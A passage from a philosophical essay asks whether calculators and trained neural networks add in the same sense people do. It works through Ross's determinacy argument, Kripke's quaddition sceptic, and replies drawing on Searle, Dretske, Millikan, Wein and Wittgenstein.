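Steps A to C do not mention machines, so they can't show that a computer does not add. For that, Ross also needs D, the premise that machines are purely physical, which Oerter accepted. To show in the same way that Hilda does not add, Oerter would need the premise that she is purely physical, and Feser pointed out that this was the point in dispute. Ross assumes that people think formally and infers from this that they are not purely physical, so he does not start by assuming that Hilda is immaterial.

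Oerter conceded on 5 November, in a post called *Goodbye, Hilda*. He had begun writing a long explanation of why Feser had missed the point, then realised that Feser had not missed it. Oerter had failed to take into account the assumption that a machine is purely physical, and he agreed that this assumption disposes of the objection without begging the question. He apologised for his tone and announced, "I am hereby giving Hilda the boot." He did not accept Ross's conclusion, and said he hoped to return to his original objection that Ross had shown only a limit on what we can know.

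### What the verdict on machines now rests on

Oerter was right to concede. He had accused Ross of contradicting himself, but that charge can rest only on claims Ross accepts, and Ross does not accept that Hilda is purely physical. Oerter did find a contradiction between Ross's premises and physicalism, but that is the contradiction Ross had set out to prove.

Feser's version also shows that Ross reasons about people and machines in opposite directions, although he uses the same principle for both:

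| | Calculator | Hilda |
|---|---|---|
| What Ross assumes | It is purely physical | She thinks formally |
| What he concludes | It does not think formally | She is not purely physical |

Neither column refers to a record of answers, so it does not matter to this argument that Hilda's answers and the calculator's would be indistinguishable on two shuffled sheets of paper. The argument also does not breach the parity principle, because Ross does not draw his conclusion about the calculator from its answers.

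A critic could renew the charge by asking why Ross starts from different assumptions about Hilda and the calculator. If he may assume that Hilda thinks formally and infer that she is not purely physical, someone else could accept steps A to C, assume that the calculator thinks formally, and infer that it is not purely physical either.

Ross can answer that we know what calculators are made of, because people build them, and that nobody in the debate believes they contain anything immaterial. For people, he relies on the claim that we cannot coherently deny that we have determinate thoughts. These are different kinds of reason, but neither depends on treating a finite record as a problem for machines but not for people.

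His reason for starting with human thought may convince me that I add, since I would be the one thinking the incoherent denial. It doesn't by itself show that Hilda adds, because the "we" in step F includes her only if I have some further reason to think that she is like me.

Since the steps are valid and both sides accept that machines are purely physical, the case against the calculator depends on premises A and B. If some physical process is determinate, or if adding need not be determinate in Ross's sense, C does not follow, and Ross has given no reason to deny that a calculator adds. He denies that we are equally unsure what people and machines are doing, and writes, "The machine cannot in principle add. We can be sure of that." But he can be no surer of this conclusion than he is of A and B.

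### The physicalist's reversal

A physicalist can agree with Ross that people add and that adding is determinate, and then argue in the other direction:

1. People add, and adding is determinate.
2. People are wholly physical.
3. So some physical process is determinate enough to be adding.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion contradicts Ross's premise that no physical process is determinate. The argument does not show that calculators add, because a physical feature that calculators lack might make a human brain's activity determinate. A physicalist could therefore agree with Ross that Hilda adds and the calculator doesn't, without believing that anything about Hilda is immaterial.

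The two arguments are ways of responding to four claims that cannot all be true. Each of the four has opponents who can keep the other three:

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| Formal thinking is determinate | The philosopher Daniel Dennett, as Feser reads him |
| No physical process is determinate | The physicalist who reverses Ross's argument |
| People think formally | Eliminative materialists, as Feser describes them |
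| People are wholly physical | Ross and Feser |

At least one of these claims must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Ross is 99% sure of each of the first three. The chance that at least one of them is false is then at most 3%, so he can give at most a 3% chance to people being wholly physical. A physicalist might instead be 99% sure of every claim except the one about physical processes. By the same reasoning, she can give that claim at most a 3% chance. Two people can therefore accept the same logic and be almost certain of opposite conclusions.

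Ross and Ramos-Díaz both present a choice that leaves out the physicalist's reversal. Ross says he will be content if his critics agree that people either have determinate thoughts that are not wholly physical or only simulate such thoughts. Ramos-Díaz offers a choice between physicalism and the possibility of definitely following a rule of logic or mathematics. These are the only options for someone who already accepts that no physical process is determinate, which the physicalist has not accepted.

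In a reply to Feser, the philosopher Peter Dillard came close to the reversal by suggesting that thoughts might be purely physical and still have a determinate meaning. He compared adding to mitosis, the process in which a cell's nucleus divides into two nuclei with the same chromosomes. He then invented "schmitosis", which is identical to mitosis for an enormous number of divisions and afterwards produces entirely different chromosomes. Every observed division fits both. Yet we do not conclude that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that something immaterial must be guiding them.

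Feser replied that the cases are not parallel, because mitosis has no meaning and Ross's argument concerns processes that do. The distinction is fair, but Ross's premise covers all physical processes, including those in cells. Ross allows that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings, but he says these are structures of a particular kind of matter and not pure functions. If we describe a cell or a molecule only by its abstract form, he says, it fits an incompatible form just as well. So he would not count cell division as a physical process with a determinate form in his sense. To refute him by example, the physicalist would need a physical process that carries out a pure function, but the example she most wants to give, a person adding, is the case in dispute.

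The reversal is also weak because it implies that there is such a process without explaining what makes it determinate. The philosopher Brian Leftow has suggested that information missing from the brain might be present in the brain and its physical surroundings together. Feser replies that we could treat a brain and its surroundings, or even the whole universe, as one large machine, and ask the same question about it that Kripke asked about the adding machine.

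Ross's own account is no more complete. He thinks understanding involves separating a form from matter, but he says that how this could happen is "totally beyond the resources of any known experimental or formal science".

Each side therefore needs independent support for the premise the other rejects. To support physicalism, Oerter pointed in December 2013 to the success of explaining things by their parts, with minds explained by brains, brains by cells, cells by molecules and molecules by particles. He admitted that the link between mind and brain was among the weaker ones. A physicalist can add that brain damage often impairs thought.

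Feser says that his tradition would lead us to expect brain damage to impair thought, because it holds that people think by means of words and images that depend on the body. Smudging a written sentence can also stop it from conveying a thought, although the thought is not made of ink. If he is right that his view and physicalism both lead us to expect the effects of brain damage, those effects do little to decide between them. The wider success of physical explanation may still favour physicalism, but how much it should count is a matter of judgement that logic does not settle.

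The claim that it is absurd to deny that people add helps Ross's side less here than it may seem to. In *Can Calculators Add?* (2021), a defender of Ross responds to the suggestion that, given the laws of physics, there is a fact about which function a calculator implements. The defender says that adding is a form of thought, not a series of outputs, and that extending the denial of adding from calculators to people ends in absurdity. But a physicalist who reverses Ross's argument starts from the premise that people add, so she can accept the whole argument against denying it and still hold that a physical process does the adding.

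## The case that machines add only through their makers and users

A milder view than Ross's allows that a calculator adds, but only because people built it to add and read its display as the answers to sums. On this view, Hilda adds whether or not anyone treats her as an adder. The calculator has a derived function, meaning one that a device has only because its makers or users give it that function. A bottle cap that replaces a lost pawn also has a derived function. It is a pawn for the rest of the game, but nothing in the metal makes it one, and if the players had lost a knight instead, the same cap could have been a knight.

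This way of distinguishing Hilda from the calculator depends on where each one's function comes from, not on how many sums either has done.

### Puppets and flight simulators

Ross wrote that the machine "adds the way puppets walk" and that "the names are analogous". Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition call a word analogous when it has several connected senses. Their usual example is "healthy", which describes both people and salads, but a salad is healthy only because of what it does for people. If "adds" works like this, it may be true that the calculator adds, although its adding depends on ours.

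Ross's other comparison, with a flight simulator, suggests the harsher conclusion that calculators don't add at all. A simulator does benefit the pilot, and calculators benefit us in a similar way. *What do calculators tell us about meaning?* (2024), the abstract of a talk, gives the example of someone who learns from a calculator that 245 × 46 = 11,270, although the calculator has no beliefs or knowledge. But a simulator stays on the ground and doesn't fly even in a secondary sense. If the comparison holds, a calculator doesn't add in a secondary sense either.

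Feser and Oerter disagreed about which of these Ross meant. Feser took him to allow that the calculator adds, given the intentions of its designers and users. Oerter (2013), in *What Does Ross Say?*, took him to deny that it adds at all. *More on the Ross/Feser argument* points out that Ross never brings in designers' intentions and limits the puppet comparison to one sentence.

Ross's text mostly supports Oerter. In his last footnote, Ross also argues that "machines do not add" because addition applies only to numbers and machines process signals. An owner's intentions would not change this, because the calculator handles the same signals whoever owns it. Ross comes close to Feser's view once, when he says in discussing Mahler's Second Symphony that the sounds of a performance do not determine a unique score "except by convention". If convention can settle which score an orchestra is playing,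 perhaps it can also settle which function a calculator is computing. But Ross does not say so, and it is safer to treat the milder view as Feser's own.

### Searle on computers and their users

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) argued that machines compute only in relation to people. His argument does not depend on Ross or on immaterial thoughts. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, he said, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it or regarded it as one. Likewise, he thought, a circuit computes only if someone interprets its physical states as symbols, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

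His reason is that we define computation in terms of symbols such as 0 and 1, and no physical property makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. He cites the philosopher Ned Block, who describes circuits in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits purely by convention.

A small example shows how much can depend on the convention. Take a standard circuit for adding binary numbers of up to four digits, which drops any carry beyond the fourth. Four wires carry each number, and each wire is at either 4 or 7 volts. Ann counts 7 volts as 1 and 4 volts as 0. Ben uses the opposite code. Both enter 2 and 3:

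| | Wires for 2 | Wires for 3 | Output wires | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (7 volts is 1) | 4 4 7 4 | 4 4 7 7 | 4 7 4 7 | 5 |
| Ben (4 volts is 1) | 7 7 4 7 | 7 7 4 4 | 7 4 4 7 | 6 |

If the answer fits into four digits, Ann gets the sum of the numbers they enter and Ben gets one more than the sum. The circuit works the same way for both, but it is an adder for Ann and something else for Ben because they read it differently.

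Searle also made the more extreme claim that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. His reason was that some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules matched the structure of the program. He thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* likewise argues that not everything is a computer, because we cannot give everything a systematic interpretation.

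Ann and Ben's circuit has limits of this kind. Changing one input while keeping the other fixed always changes its output. In multiplication, if one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. So no code that gives every pattern of voltages a different number, with 0 among them, could make this circuit a multiplier. The physical facts rule out many readings but leave more than one, which is enough for Searle's argument.

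Some philosophers hoped to do without the interpreter by breaking a computation into simpler steps. Searle describes a machine that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, and that adds by converting the numerals to binary and working on the digits. At the lowest level, it does nothing more intelligent than print a zero or erase a one. But he says that even at that level someone has to treat the voltages as zeros and ones, and that for a computer bought in a shop, this is the user.

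Searle thinks a person doing long division differs from a machine because she consciously follows the rule, and this explains what she writes. The machine only behaves as if it were following the rule. He says the unconscious processes in a brain compute nothing by themselves either, so he does not give brains special treatment. On his view, Hilda adds because she consciously follows the rule for addition. But he assumes that the rule in her mind is addition, which Kripke's sceptic asks him to show.

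### Dretske on what the numerals mean to the machine

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske argues that machines lack something essential to thinking. A calculator's symbols, he says, mean something to us but nothing to the calculator. His objection is not to the calculator's narrow range of abilities, since he cannot speak Turkish or recognise a nasturtium and is no less a thinking being for that.

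Dretske (1986) states in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* that symbols count as information only if they have "a relevance for the entity manipulating them". When Hilda adds up her shopping on a calculator, she learns from the total whether she can pay for it. The calculator has nothing to buy, and no total is better or worse for it than any other.

In a passage that Hauser and Rapaport quote, Dretske explained why he insisted that machines do even something as modest as adding only through their makers and users. If a computer has even the ability to add, he wrote, "the barriers between mind and machine have been breached", and nothing guarantees that any of them will last.

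Rapaport thought the calculator Cal met a requirement of this sort. Its buttons and display carry numerals, and its wiring contains structures that serve as numbers, so Cal can connect the two. He conceded that the structures in the wiring might only be more numerals. He also considered the suggestion that only a person and an abacus together calculate, never the abacus itself. If the same were true of calculators, "the calculator adds" would be short for "somebody adds with the calculator". Rapaport rejected this for Cal because he thought anything that executes an algorithm for calculating can calculate.

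Another of Rapaport's examples is a problem for the milder view. Someone who has never learned to add could follow instructions for using a calculator. Rapaport says that she would be adding by pressing the keys, although she could truthfully say that she did not know how to add. She cannot be the source of the calculator's function, because she does not understand addition. On the milder view, the function would have to come from the designers or from other people who use such machines.

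Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes Dretske's theory as an attempt to show how a physical thing could have meaning of its own. Dretske did not think that meaning had to come from something immaterial. On his view, a pocket calculator lacks meaning of its own, but some other physical thing might have it.

### Intentions do not have to be immaterial

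In a comment on Oerter's post, a reader whom Oerter addresses as Richard pointed out that physicalists generally believe in human intentions too. If a calculator needs its designers' intentions in order to add, it follows that designers have intentions, but nothing follows about what intentions are made of. Richard concluded that Feser's version of the argument would not help Ross unless Ross had already refuted physicalism. Oerter agreed.

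Searle holds both that a calculator computes only for its users and that the users' thoughts are biological events in their brains, which shows that the two beliefs can go together.

Feser could reply that a physical intention would need an interpreter of its own. If the designer's intention is a state of her brain, we can ask whether it was an intention to build an adder or a quadder, and there is no second designer whose intention could settle the question. He would be right that the borrowing has to end somewhere, since a function that every owner had borrowed from somebody else would have no source. But it could end in something physical unless no physical process is determinate, which is the disputed premise of Ross's main argument. The milder view gives us no new reason to accept that premise.

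### Purposes without a designer

A physicalist who rejects the premise still has to explain how a brain could have a function that nobody gave it. Ruth Millikan (1990) gives an evolutionary explanation in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. She thinks that meaning addition by "plus" is a matter of having a purpose, and that our most basic purposes are biological, like the heart's purpose of pumping blood. A purpose of this kind is an effect that explains why a mechanism survived and spread. Hearts also make a noise, but they did not spread because of it.

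Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. Biologists found that its turns fit a rule. The turn equals the angle of the female's image on the male's retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees a second, the result is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The fly almost certainly does no arithmetic. Its nervous system produces turns that fit the rule, and flies inherited that nervous system because such turns brought males and females together.

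Millikan then invents a rival rule in the style of quaddition. Suppose no female has ever flown past at an angle that made her image cross the male's retina in a certain direction at 500 to 510 degrees a second. Every successful chase in history then also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male stays put at those speeds. Millikan argues that following the quoverfly rule is not one of the fly's purposes, because the exception does not help explain why its ancestors caught females. In the same way, the color of a red fur-lined coat does not help explain why it keeps its wearer warm.

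She says the same even if hoverflies have a real blind spot at those speeds. Their dispositions (what they would do in given circumstances) would then fit the quoverfly rule perfectly. But staying put never helped a hoverfly breed, so a fly that stayed put would be failing to follow the original rule. In the same way, someone who makes mistakes with long columns of figures can still be trying to add.

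Evolution cannot have selected anyone for getting 68 + 57 right, so Millikan also needs purposes that an animal acquires in its own lifetime. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will then avoid the taste of soap. Avoiding soap becomes one of its purposes even if no rat has eaten soap before, because the rat inherited a mechanism for avoiding whatever it ate before falling ill. Millikan thinks schooling gives people the purpose of adding in a broadly similar way, by working on inherited abilities to form concepts. She leaves the details to psychologists, so her answer is an outline.

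If the outline is right, Hilda has a function that did not come from a designer, and she could still be wholly physical. But Ross could not accept that this makes her an adder in his sense. A pure function is wholly present in a single case, whereas Millikan thinks Hilda's sum is an addition partly because of her history and her species' history. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) describe the reasons we mean plus, on Millikan's account, as "external".

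*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a different difficulty, raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If all flies and only flies are small, dark flying things, then an animal that evolved to catch flies also evolved to catch small, dark flying things, and biology gives us no reason to prefer one description. Millikan's remark about the coat doesn't help, because neither description contains a part we could drop. Quaddition does contain such a part, its threshold, so her answer works better against Kripke's example than against Fodor's.

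Even to rule out quaddition, she needs the threshold to be a real complication and not just an odd way of describing things. She admits assuming an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones such as grue. Ross would not accept that the history of evolution picks out a single function, because he holds that even the entire cosmos, which includes that history, fits incompatible functions.

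### When nobody wrote the procedure

Engineers who design a pocket calculator work out an adding circuit and then build it. To train a neural network to add, engineers can instead give it pairs of numbers with their sums and a measure of error called the loss. Training adjusts the network's internal settings, or weights, to reduce the loss. The trained network may add by a method that nobody wrote down.

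*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and argues that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. If that is right, Millikan's reply to the quoverfly also applies to trained weights. If training kept certain weights because they gave correct sums, a clause about what happens above some untested threshold does not help explain why it kept them.

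People still chose the training goal, and a defender of the milder view may say that this choice gave the network its function. The choice shapes what the network learns, but it does not guarantee that the network's function is the one the engineers had in mind. Suppose they want an adder, but a faulty script changes the answer to 5 in every training example that includes a number of 57 or more, and the network learns the examples perfectly. The network is an adder that goes wrong whenever a number reaches 57 if the engineers' intentions fix its function, but a quadder that makes no mistakes if its training does. An engineer who discovered the script would probably say that the network had learned the wrong function, and that seems the better description.

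The link to anyone's intentions can be even weaker with a language model. Engineers may train the model to predict the next word in a text without choosing addition as a goal. If it learns to add because the text contains sums, they have not given it that function as an engineer gives a calculator the function of adding.

Hilda also learned to add from examples. Her teacher chose the sums, marked the answers and wanted her to learn addition. If choosing the training goal is enough to make a function derived, then Hilda's adding derives from her teacher's, and her teacher's derives from an earlier teacher's. So the milder view needs another difference between Hilda and the network. Dretske's requirement supplies one, because Hilda can use a total for her own purposes.

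Some trained systems may come closer to meeting it than others. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* distinguishes supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct examples, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the effects of what it does. Butlin argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, but that only reinforcement learning gives rise to goals. On this view, a network trained on worked sums would have no goal that its answers could serve, while a system that learned to add because adding helped it reach a goal would have one.

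The defender may object that engineers choose what such a system is rewarded for, so its goals are borrowed too. But Hilda did not choose to feel hunger, and nobody thinks her hunger belongs to someone else. The defender would have to explain why a goal that engineers set on purpose belongs less to the system than a goal that evolution produced without purpose belongs to a person.

A network could have the function of adding and still not understand addition. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) draws on Millikan's theory of language, which explains a word's meaning without appealing to a mental state behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if the theory fits language models, it does not justify crediting them with mental properties. Ross considers adding a form of understanding, so he could accept that a network has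 a function of its own and still deny that it adds.

### What the milder view has to pay for

Oerter's original charge of a double standard doesn't apply to the milder view. On this view, the calculator does add, and its finite record doesn't count against it. The difference between Hilda and the calculator lies in how calculators come to exist and what people do with them, and we have plenty of evidence about both. This is consistent with the parity principle, which requires equal treatment only where the evidence is of the same kind.

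The defender has to show that people have purposes that need no outside interpreter. Neither Hilda's correct answers nor a calculator's can show this. Kripke's sceptic will ask whether the calculator's designers meant to build an adder or a quadder. If there is no fact about what they meant, they can't give the calculator a definite function, and it is no more an adder than it would be without them. Feser answers the sceptic with immaterial thoughts, and Millikan with a history of selection and an assumption about natural properties. Both answers are more controversial than the observation that people make calculators.

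The view is also harder to defend for trained networks than for pocket calculators. Someone who says that a network's adding is borrowed because people chose its training, but ignores that people also chose Hilda's schooling, applies a double standard to the histories of the network and Hilda rather than to their records.

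## The case that adding is a matter of practice and reliable results

Ross and Feser both hold that real adding settles the answer to every possible sum, and conclude that a calculator cannot do this by itself. We can also hold Hilda and the calculator to a single standard by requiring less for something to count as adding. Wein did so in his guest post *Purity of Form and Function* (23 November 2013), arguing that nothing we observe requires pure functions, in people or in machines. Kripke had already described a different way to lower the standard, which starts from the circumstances in which we are willing to say that somebody adds.

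### Doing without pure functions

Ross writes that when he squares a number he thinks "in the form" N × N = N². Wein cannot tell what this means. Ross doesn't seem to mean that we recite the formula to ourselves. And if squaring needs a definition in terms of multiplying, multiplying presumably needs one too, and so on without end. Wein finds pure functions too obscure to refute, so instead of relying on this regress he argues that we don't need them.

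On Wein's account, the only formulas involved in arithmetic are those we can observe in writing, speech or conscious thought, and physical processes that are neither conscious nor verbal produce them. Most adults can say what 7 + 5 is without consulting a rule. If we ask Hilda how she did a sum, she may state a rule, but her statement is another product of the process, not the process itself. Wein sees no reason why such processes could not account for everything we observe when people do sums. He adds that the burden of proof is on Ross, who claims to have ruled out every physical account of adding, not on the physicalist who has yet to complete one.

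Ross answers that processes like these would only simulate adding. Wein calls this "an empty verbal distinction". If "simulated adding" just means adding without a pure function, then people who lack pure functions do only simulate adding, but we have learned nothing new about them. If it means something worse, as when a toddler scribbles figures and pretends to do sums, then Ross needs an argument that people without pure functions are no better off than the toddler. Wein thinks the answer sounds strong only because readers assume the worse meaning, when Ross is entitled to just the harmless one. Wein declines to say whether we "really" square numbers, and prefers to say that we don't think in pure forms.

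Ross's own comparison with a flight simulator helps Wein. A pilot who spends eight hours simulating a flight from London to New York is still in London, so the simulation clearly hasn't done what a flight does. But someone who adds up a restaurant bill on a calculator gets the same total she would have reached by hand, so the result is just as good even if the calculator only simulates adding.

Wein is also untroubled by indeterminacy and says that his calculator realises both addition and quaddition with a threshold above its range. The blog post *More on Ross and indeterminacy* describes a circuit small enough to check this for every input. The circuit takes two numbers from 0 to 7 and shows an exclamation mark if their total is 8 or more. It gives the sum for 36 of the 64 pairs and an exclamation mark for the other 28. The blogger finds it natural to say that the circuit agrees with addition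 wherever the total is below 8, and challenges Ross's defenders to name an incompatible function that the circuit satisfies.

A function that gives the sum when the total is below 8, and 5 otherwise, also agrees with the circuit on the same 36 pairs. But we already knew exactly what the circuit does with every pair it accepts, and naming the rival function doesn't change that. Wein thinks nothing of substance depends on which function we say the circuit realises. He compares this to asking whether someone on the borderline between childhood and adulthood is a child or an adult. There may be no answer, but only because our words are vague, not because anything about the person is mysterious.

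Ross would reply that "child" is a vague word, whereas addition and quaddition are precise. Wein can accept this and say that the loose word is "realises". But he is wrong to say that Ross gives no argument for the claim that people without pure functions would only be simulating. Ross spends a section of his paper on one, and Wein doesn't answer it. Wein also doesn't say what something has to do to count as adding in the everyday sense. Reliable results cannot be enough, or the cardboard "calculator" with a single sum on it would add too.

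### When a teacher says that a pupil can add

Kripke distinguished two ways of responding to his sceptic. A "straight" response identifies the fact that makes it true that someone means addition, as Millikan tried to do with evolutionary history. A "sceptical" response concedes that there is no such fact and explains why we can still say that people mean addition. Kripke developed a sceptical response on Wittgenstein's behalf and compared it to David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume gave up looking for a hidden link between cause and effect and instead explained how we come to talk of causes.

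Kripke explains when we may say that someone, whom he calls Jones, means addition by "+". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that Jones's answers must agree with the community's "in enough cases, especially the simple ones". Jones may make mistakes, but they should rarely be bizarre, such as answering 5 to 68 + 57. They should usually look like slips in a procedure he shares with us.

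Suppose a teacher marks these answers from two pupils:

| Sum | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 34 + 25 | 59 | 59 |
| 19 + 19 | 28 | 38 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

Each pupil has three answers right and one wrong, but the teacher treats them differently. She sees that Maya forgot to carry the one, and when she points to the column, Maya changes 28 to 38. The teacher concludes that Maya can add but needs to be more careful. Tom wrote 5 for 68 + 57. No slip in the usual method gives that answer, so the teacher asks him about it. If he says that big numbers always make 5, she will conclude that he has learned to do something other than add.

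After some more lessons, Tom gets sums of this size right, and the teacher reports that he can add. She has not ruled out every variant of quaddition, and she had no set number of correct answers in mind. If Tom later answers 5 to a sum with six-digit numbers, she may take her verdict back. But she was entitled to give it, because she was not claiming to have found something in him that settles every possible sum. Her report is also useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who wants to buy five apples and needs to know which grocers calculate as she does and which have habits more like quaddition.

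The sceptical solution is about when we may say that Tom means addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this account we judge what other people mean by whether their use of a word agrees with ours. The account therefore needs a community, and it has no place for a language that only one person could understand. It does not imply that the community decides by majority what 68 and 57 add up to, and Kripke's sceptic never disputed that the answer is 125.

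The most serious objection is that nobody can state this solution without relying on facts of the kind it gives up. The philosopher Paul Boghossian and others have raised it in several forms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out. If we say that "Tom means addition" is strictly false but useful to say when Tom's answers agree with ours, we are giving a rule for using the sentence. But if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there is no fact about whether anyone is following this one.

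The same difficulty arises if the teacher's sentence has some job other than stating a fact, as "Let's write a fugue!" expresses a plan. We might say that Glenn uses "Let's write a fugue!" correctly if he plans to write a fugue. A sceptic can suggest another rule, on which the sentence is correct before a certain date if he plans to write a fugue, and after that date if he plans to write a novel. If the date is late enough, everything Glenn ever says will fit both rules. To say which rule governs his sentence, we would need a fact about Glenn or his community, and the sceptic says there are no such facts.

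The philosopher George Wilson avoids part of this objection by reading Kripke differently. On his reading, there are facts about meaning, but nobody fixes them in advance by pairing a word with a function. We settle what we mean by a word only as we go on using it. Critics answer that the sceptic can raise the same doubt about Wilson's facts.

The objection is strong against the sceptical solution as a theory of meaning, but weaker against the description of what teachers do. Teachers judge by agreement, using finite evidence, and nobody thinks them careless for not having ruled out quaddition with a threshold of a billion. A finite record can therefore meet the everyday standard for saying that someone can add. Ross would say that meeting this standard is not the same as adding.

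### Whether a calculator could pass on the same terms

A calculator's answers match ours in more cases than Maya's do, including all the simple ones. When a number is too long for it, it usually displays an error message, which is less bizarre than answering 5. So the calculator passes if the test is agreement in answers. But Kripke's test was for what Jones *means* by "+", and Oerter observes that neither Ross nor his opponents think an adding machine means anything by what it does. The test may not apply to something that means nothing by its answers.

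In his notes on the foundations of mathematics, Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined that such a machine had come into existence by accident, and that an animal walking over its keys made it produce the product of 25 and 20. He wanted to say that the signs of mathematics must also be used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics, as when we use numerals to count apples or pay bills. Nobody uses the accidental machine for anything, so the figure it produces is not yet the answer to a calculation.

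Wittgenstein's condition resembles the milder view, on which calculators add only through their makers and users, but it applies to people's signs as well. If a tribe wrote rows of numerals only to decorate their walls, and never counted anything, they would not be doing arithmetic, even if every row happened to be a correct sum. On the milder view, Hilda's adding comes from Hilda, whereas on Wittgenstein's it depends on a practice that she did not create, and in which a calculator on a shop counter also has a place.

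Wittgenstein also doubted that we could find out what counts as a correct answer by looking inside a person or a machine. Raleigh writes in *Wittgenstein’s Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* that Wittgenstein often made this point with a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. We don't want to say that the holes mean whatever they make the pianola do, because a damaged one may only hiss and bang. So we say that they mean what they would make a pianola in good condition do, but then we need to know what good condition is. On Raleigh's reading, Wittgenstein thought that mechanistic explanations of the human mind face the same problem, so he applied one standard to people and machines in this respect.

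Wittgenstein approached the question of whether machines can think by looking at how we talk. Livengood and Sytsma quote a passage in *Empirical Investigations* in which he compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" He expects his readers to feel that a machine can't, and asks them to notice how they are using their words when they say so. Elsewhere he wrote that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks. This remark about usage leaves room for a machine that is enough like a human being, but a pocket calculator is unlikely to qualify.

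*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce outputs that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this account, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Maya takes part in such a practice, as she shows when she groans at having forgotten to carry the one. If a calculator displays 28 for 19 + 19, we throw it away rather than reason with it.

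Someone who excludes the calculator for this reason is not applying a double standard. We can observe the difference, and it does not depend on the calculator's record being finite. But the requirement is stricter than the one we usually apply to children. A boy who gets his sums right but cannot say why he carries the one can still add by ordinary standards. The requirement also does not exclude every machine. A program that finds its own slip when someone questions an answer, and explains the step it missed, would meet more of the requirement than the boy does. A critic who still denied that the program adds would have to name something else it lacks.

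*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests that machines might have practices of their own. It describes artificial agents that learned to coordinate on a task by trial and error, and developed signals that nobody had given them. They used the signals regularly, as part of a shared activity, and an observer could check whether a use was correct. The paper leaves open whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one. It says the answer depends on one's philosophical commitments, because the facts about their behaviour are the same either way.

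*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies the quaddition argument to language models. A model learns from finitely many past uses of "plus". These uses also fit any number of functions like quaddition, so the paper concludes that a model based on them alone cannot capture what the word means. But Maya's lessons were finite too, and Kripke's sceptic originally made the argument about people. On the sceptical solution, nothing inside Maya makes up for the shortage of examples. Instead, other people keep checking her answers against theirs, and they can check a model's answers in the same way.

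### The charge of incoherence

Ross devotes a section of his paper to people who would escape his argument by lowering the standard. He imagines an opponent who says that we only simulate addition, and that the absence of pure adding is no odder than the absence of perfect triangles. Ross calls the cost of saying this "astronomical". Feser finds four separate costs in his discussion:

- It is wildly implausible that nobody has ever added two numbers or reasoned by modus ponens.
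- Mathematics and logic are bodies of knowledge that people acquired by doing these things, and the natural sciences depend on both.
- If nobody ever reasons in a valid form, then no argument is valid, including any argument for the opponent's own view.
- To deny that we add, we must grasp what adding would be, and grasping this is already a thought as determinate as the ones the opponent denies.

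Ross also considers a more cautious opponent, who says only that we *might* be simulating. He answers that we can mistakenly think we are adding only if we have a clear idea of what adding is. So even this mistake requires a thought of the kind that, in his view, no physical process could fully realise. Similarly, he argues that anyone who says chess players never castle, but only simulate castling, must explain what the players are simulating.

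The last of Feser's four costs is the most ambitious, because it would make the opponent's view impossible to state. It depends on the following steps:

1. To deny that anyone adds, I must understand what adding is.
2. To understand what adding is, I must be thinking of addition and not of quaddition.
3. If I am thinking of addition and not of quaddition, my thought is determinate in Ross's sense, so that it settles every possible case by itself.
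4. So if I can deny that anyone adds, at least one of my thoughts is determinate in Ross's sense.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to reject, at least if we take "thinking of addition" in the everyday way, but step 3 is doubtful. A defender of the sceptical solution will say that I am thinking of addition because I can define it, tell it apart from quaddition and accept correction from others when I get it wrong. None of this requires a thought that settles every case by itself. Ross needs a reason to think that these abilities are not enough, and he can't simply repeat that thoughts about addition are determinate, because his opponent disputes that.

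Kripke would have agreed with Ross that we cannot give up meaning altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and "self-defeating". The encyclopedia credits Wilson with separating this radical conclusion from the more basic one that no fact about a speaker does what the sceptic demands. Ross's argument is effective against the radical conclusion, but to answer someone who accepts only the basic one, he would also have to show that the basic conclusion leads to the radical one. Boghossian tries to show this, and his objection supports Ross's case more than step 3 does.

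Wein's position is harder to refute, because he doesn't deny that we add. He says he doesn't understand what pure functions are supposed to be and sees no reason to believe in them. We can refuse to believe in something without having a definite idea of it, as most people do with auras. But Wein offers arguments, so he still has to answer the charge that his view would leave no argument valid.

### Dillard's answer and Feser's rejoinder

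In *Ross revisited*, Dillard (2014) tried to answer that charge on behalf of a naturalist who, like the American philosopher W. V. Quine, states everything in a formal language. He said that whether one sentence of such a language follows from others has nothing to do with facts about human thinking. In a passage Feser quotes, Dillard compared this to the way photosynthesis in the ferns of the Smoky Mountains does not depend on facts about Tasmanian devils.

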